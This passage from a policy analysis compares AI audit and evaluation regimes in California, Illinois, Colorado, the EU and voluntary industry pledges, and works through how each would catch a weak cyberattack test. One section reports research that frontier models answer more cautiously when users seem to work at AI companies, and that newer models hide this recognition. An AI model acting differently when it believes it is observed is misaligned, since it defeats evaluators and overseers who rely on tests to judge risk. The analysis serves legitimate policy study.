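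A group such as a trade association might also sincerely believe that audits are too expensive and that documents without audits achieve little. It would be much more damning if a group had lobbied to remove SB 53's audits and later cited their absence as a reason to repeal the law. None of the statements in the table shows a group doing this.

Opponents quoted experts who supported regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition repeatedly cited the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto. It used the report's doubts about thresholds based on company size and its warning that developers should take care when disclosing specific vulnerabilities. It gave less weight to the report's case for outside assessment of risks. This shows that industry groups will quote selectively from people who want stronger safeguards, so they could do the same with a researcher who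 calls SB 53 toothless.

Stanford Law School's gap analysis judges SB 53 inadequate for catastrophic risk, but it also notes that SB 1047 would have scored better on several principles and that California "politically rejected" the relevant provisions. An opponent of regulation could easily quote the first judgement and leave out the rest. Critics can make such selective quotation harder by naming the replacement they want in the same sentence as their complaint.

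### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado went further than California or New York by repealing an AI law before it took effect. The state's 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing reservations, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a page from the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

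Legislators tried to revise the act in 2025, but a special session that summer changed only its starting date, Government Technology reports. The date moved from February 2026 to 30 June. Polis signed the act's replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law will apply from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

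Colorado's legislators removed the duty of care from the state's AI Act but kept duties to inform people and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If they had accepted the box-ticking criticism, they might have kept the duty of care and removed the paperwork instead. They did drop annual impact assessments, which Matt Perault of a16z has called paperwork, so critics of documentation got part of what they wanted. EPIC objects that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

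Lawyers who followed the repeal mostly attribute it to the act's cost and breadth. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, lists the act's broad scope, the possible burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) cites scrutiny of the act's breadth by the federal government and Polis.

Colorado was also under legal pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's Attorney General said he would not enforce it that summer. President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI laws. These pressures are enough to explain the repeal. Any influence from safety researchers is unproven, and their writing about frontier models had little to do with discrimination in hiring or lending.

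The new law also had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes in response to concerns about overregulation.

Goodwin connects those concerns with the European Union's decision in May 2026 to delay parts of its AI Act. The simplification law that followed took effect on 27 July. It postponed duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those duties include the technical documentation and formal risk management that developers at the German-linked startup found unhelpful. The law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. a16z prefers this kind of rule, which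 targets harmful uses.

A delay relieves companies of costs, but it is an odd response to a duty that does not work, because the duty will be no more useful when it takes effect. Reed and colleagues' complaint that compliance with the AI Act becomes a tick-box activity resembles the industry's own complaints about the act. The resemblance does not show that European legislators relied on their work or any other work from the safety side, and no one has established that they did.

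### A stronger law in Illinois

Illinois legislators had little trouble passing a stronger AI law in 2026, which suggests that complaints about empty rules are not driving deregulation. In May, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, a frontier AI law similar to California's that also requires independent audits, and the Senate vote was nearly unanimous. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Mondaq.

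Illinois is also the best test of the box-ticking argument as a lobbying tactic, because an opponent, NetChoice, openly called the audits "theater". Legislators kept the audits but gave companies until January 2028 to prepare. California had planned a similar delay before it dropped its own audit requirement.

OpenAI endorsed the bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". Less than a year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53. At the time, Transformer quoted AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who suspected the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

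OpenAI's later conduct fits that suspicion less well but does not refute it. Mondaq notes that OpenAI welcomed the three state laws as the beginning of "a de facto national framework". In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A company could support such rules to make every developer safer, to avoid fifty different state laws, or both. OpenAI's response to a federal bill that lets states go further would help show which reason matters more to the company.

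Illinois legislators responded to the complaint that safety rules are a formality by requiring audits, which counts against the idea that the complaint reliably weakens such rules. But Illinois is only one state, and a law with audits may have been easier to pass once companies were already complying with California's law.

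## How newer laws and proposals try to answer the criticism

Most of the laws and proposals that followed SB 53 have someone outside the company check its work. They differ in whether that person tests the AI system or only confirms that the company did what it promised in its own documents.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The bill requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028.

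The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits the audit to one section of the law. That section requires a developer to write a framework, follow it, publish reports on its models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is good enough. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with it either.

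The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law does not define the term. A demanding auditor could therefore ask who decides that a safety test was thorough enough, while a less demanding one could list some job titles and committee meetings. Michael Power thought audits usually go wrong in this second way.

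California's abandoned audit requirement would have made the auditor report any promise too vague to check. Illinois does not require auditors to do this, so a developer can still make its audit easier by promising less.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who is too critical may still lose next year's contract. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could probably have assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, as researchers did in Gujarat.

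Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it decides what qualifies. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue, may therefore know less about a violation than the auditor does.

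Failing to follow the framework is a violation, though a bad audit alone is not. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit could therefore give Illinois's Attorney General evidence that California's would have to get from a whistleblower or the press. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which might let them fix some problems before the state learns of them.

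Critics on both sides have a point about these audits. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it does not create those standards, which NetChoice said were missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants examiners to judge whether a framework is adequate, which Illinois does not require.

Illinois lets a developer comply with its law by following a federal one, but only if the federal law requires audits at least roughly as strict as its own. This is a much stricter condition than the one OpenAI proposed to California in 2025.

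### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first requires a state agency to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to do so, according to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page. The law sets no date for recognising the first organisation, and under its express terms no developer has to hire one.

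These organisations could carry out substantive tests. Each applicant must propose the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation. The company being assessed pays market rates, which cannot depend on the result. Every year, each organisation reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found at any company.

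An earlier, more ambitious version would have had a seven-member commission write two sets of standards, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One set covered compliance with state law. The other, an "advanced safety standard", would have addressed whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose and potential harm. Developers could have ignored the advanced standard, but it would have given customers and courts an official account of what good safety looks like. The final law contains neither the commission nor the standards.

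The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet warned that states would adopt conflicting standards "without a clear corresponding improvement in safety outcomes". This is close to the box-ticking criticism, but TechNet was using it against a voluntary standard that was supposed to measure outcomes. The Alliance for Secure AI had praised the commission because it could update safety standards without a new statute, but legislators removed that power.

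Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still called it a "landmark law" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It may deserve that description if a later law makes the assessments compulsory.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors. The final text, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered from January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, and an auditor could complete one without running the model.

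The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. A useful rule requires the report to describe what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in access. An auditor who saw only a one-page summary of a safety test would have to say so.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor can apply the day after finishing, which gives auditors who want a job at the company a reason to be lenient.

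Licensed accountants can meet the independence and competence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This arrangement makes sense for checking internal controls, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. Developers face no new penalty under either law, although they may have a legal reason to hire a recognised organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage audits, but it could also repeat the pattern Lauren Edelman found in employment law, where judges gave companies credit for procedures that achieved little.

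The two laws may matter most in the next debate over compulsory audits. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked rules of professional conduct. That objection will be harder to make if the registry works.

Supporters also avoided disparaging the existing law. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, called the bills "the next logical step" in California's leadership on AI. An opponent of regulation could not easily quote this as proof that SB 53 is worthless. But nothing suggests that the network chose its words for that reason, or that safety advocates in general have changed how they talk about documentation duties.

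### The European Union can test models itself

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Neither Illinois nor California gives its officials a comparable power to test a model.

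Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, so the evaluators need not depend on the company for their fees. The Commission can also request measures that include withdrawing a model from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times what Illinois could seek for a first violation.

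The Commission's power to evaluate models is still weaker than a compulsory test before release, because the Commission does not have to use it and the Act sets no numerical pass mark. Matt Perault's objection that a government benchmark amounts to licensing also has less force here, since a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval.

Martino Lena worries instead that European officials may enforce standards that the companies largely define. Many developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Lena argues that the code lists what a company must disclose but lets the company decide how much detail is relevant, so "a provider can meet requirements while disclosing little".

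One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, which sometimes refused to attempt a dangerous task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice because a model that refuses may still be capable of the task. Another company could count them as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer. Better science would not entirely settle how to count refusals, because the choice depends on which mistake the tester would rather make.

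She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, including when to stop testing. Each developer would record its decision and reasons at every point. Officials could see, for example, that four companies tested for a month and a fifth for a day. This would add another documentation duty, and a company could answer carelessly, but a careless answer would be harder to hide if competitors had answered the same question.

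Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, where they could see problems that a company's documents leave out.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the plan on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would get about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

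An evaluator with that access could do much more than check documents. They could read the plan for a safety test, watch staff run it and ask for a harder one. They could also find problems early enough for the developer to fix them before the model's release.

But the people Krywko interviewed were sceptical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. He also worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

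They also distrust Anthropic's right to redact. The company could remove findings that are proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not those that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes, but a company that controls both the building and the redactions has a lot of influence over what the public learns.

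A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic made this one only days after it declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but thinks regulators should not have to rely on good faith.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though NDTV Profit reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The external auditor could do much the same job as the one in Illinois, but without an Attorney General to act on the findings. Opponents of regulation have little to object to in such an agreement, and advocates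 of binding rules are unlikely to be satisfied with it for the same reason.

### Proposals to judge whether the framework is good enough

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, goes further than Illinois on audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer complies with the law. Developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and provide unredacted records. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

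A developer that followed a vague framework perfectly could still get a bad report. But auditors would have to decide what "adequate" means, and in Illinois, NetChoice already objects to letting them judge vague terms.

Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the plan, an independent evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would state in the review whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the danger. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

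Amodei went further in an essay that month. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory third-party tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. These would be fully substantive tests, with all the measurement difficulties that such tests involve. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 did not go as far, because it allowed only a judge to suspend a model.

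Other states are moving more slowly. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations are practical. In its letter to the California committee, TechNet mentions a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, which it sees as the start of another patchwork of state rules.

### Who could do the work

All of these plans need skilled auditors, and few exist. Chiodo argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. If he is right, a firm that audits a frontier developer needs specialists in training, security, monitoring and several other fields, and developers want to hire the same people.

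Auditors also need computing power, which they may have to get from the company they are investigating. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing services that OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR's findings may still be right, but an investigator that relies on free computing from the company under investigation is not fully independent. A public fund could pay for the computing, as Anthropic's June proposal suggests.

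Even a skilled and well-funded auditor may get misleading results. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently when the task stays the same and only the user's apparent identity changes. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at an AI company. An embedded evaluator who uses the company's internal tools might look like one of its employees.

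Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt replies that this cannot warn anyone about a new problem before it happens.

These are better reasons to start with modest audits and improve them than to wait, because few people will train as auditors of frontier models until somebody has to hire them.

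### How each design would handle a weak test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release". In March 2028, an engineer spends an afternoon having a new model try once to break into each of ten simulated company networks. It fails every time. The developer publishes this result honestly and releases the model in Europe and the United States.

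In fact, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model fails all ten is:

> 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the test was more likely than not to find nothing. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a single network would get in at least once with a probability of:

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The company has kept its promise and released a dangerous model.

| Design | Would it catch the weak test? | When? | What would follow? |
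|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit | Probably not, because the company ran the test it had promised | Months after release, if at all | A recommendation at most, unless the company broke a more specific promise |
| California's two laws | Only if the company chose to hire an organisation that repeated the test properly | Whenever the company asked for the check | No penalty; the findings might matter in a later lawsuit |
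| European Commission's evaluation | Probably, if officials chose to examine this model | Most likely after release | Corrective measures, possibly including withdrawal, and a large fine for refusing |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably, if they could talk to the engineer | Before release | A critical report, but the company could release the model anyway |
| White House accord | Only if the auditor examined the quality of tests | Whenever the auditor looked | No legal consequence |
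| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably, because the auditor would judge whether safeguards were adequate | Within about six months | Possible referral to the Attorney General |
| Compulsory testing (Amodei's June essay) | Yes, if the outside test was better than the company's | Before release | The government could block the release |

The result in Illinois depends heavily on the wording of the framework. If the company had promised 200 hours of testing by experienced hackers, an auditor could compare the promise with staff records and quickly find the violation. The company that made the vague promise is less likely to be penalized by the state than one that promised 200 hours and delivered 150. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to state how much effort goes into each test, and by asking the auditor to judge whether that effort was enough.

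The company could also get into trouble for its public statements. It could truthfully say that the model failed in ten attempts, but an afternoon's testing does not support the claim that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and the Attorney General of California or Illinois could argue that this claim was misleading. The company would answer that it made the claim in good faith, and it would have to persuade a court that relying on ten attempts was reasonable.

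European officials could also point to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. One attempt per network would be hard to defend under that requirement. Officials could demand the test records, notice how little the company had done and run a better test. But by then the model might have been on sale for months, and thieves could have used or copied it.

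Embedded evaluators would probably see the weak test first, but they could not stop the release. The Commission could act against the model but would probably find out late. A law could combine early knowledge with the power to act by sending the evaluators' findings straight to a regulator that can delay a release. Hungary's proposal comes closest to this, because the evaluators inside the laboratory would work for the same authority that can order a model off the market.
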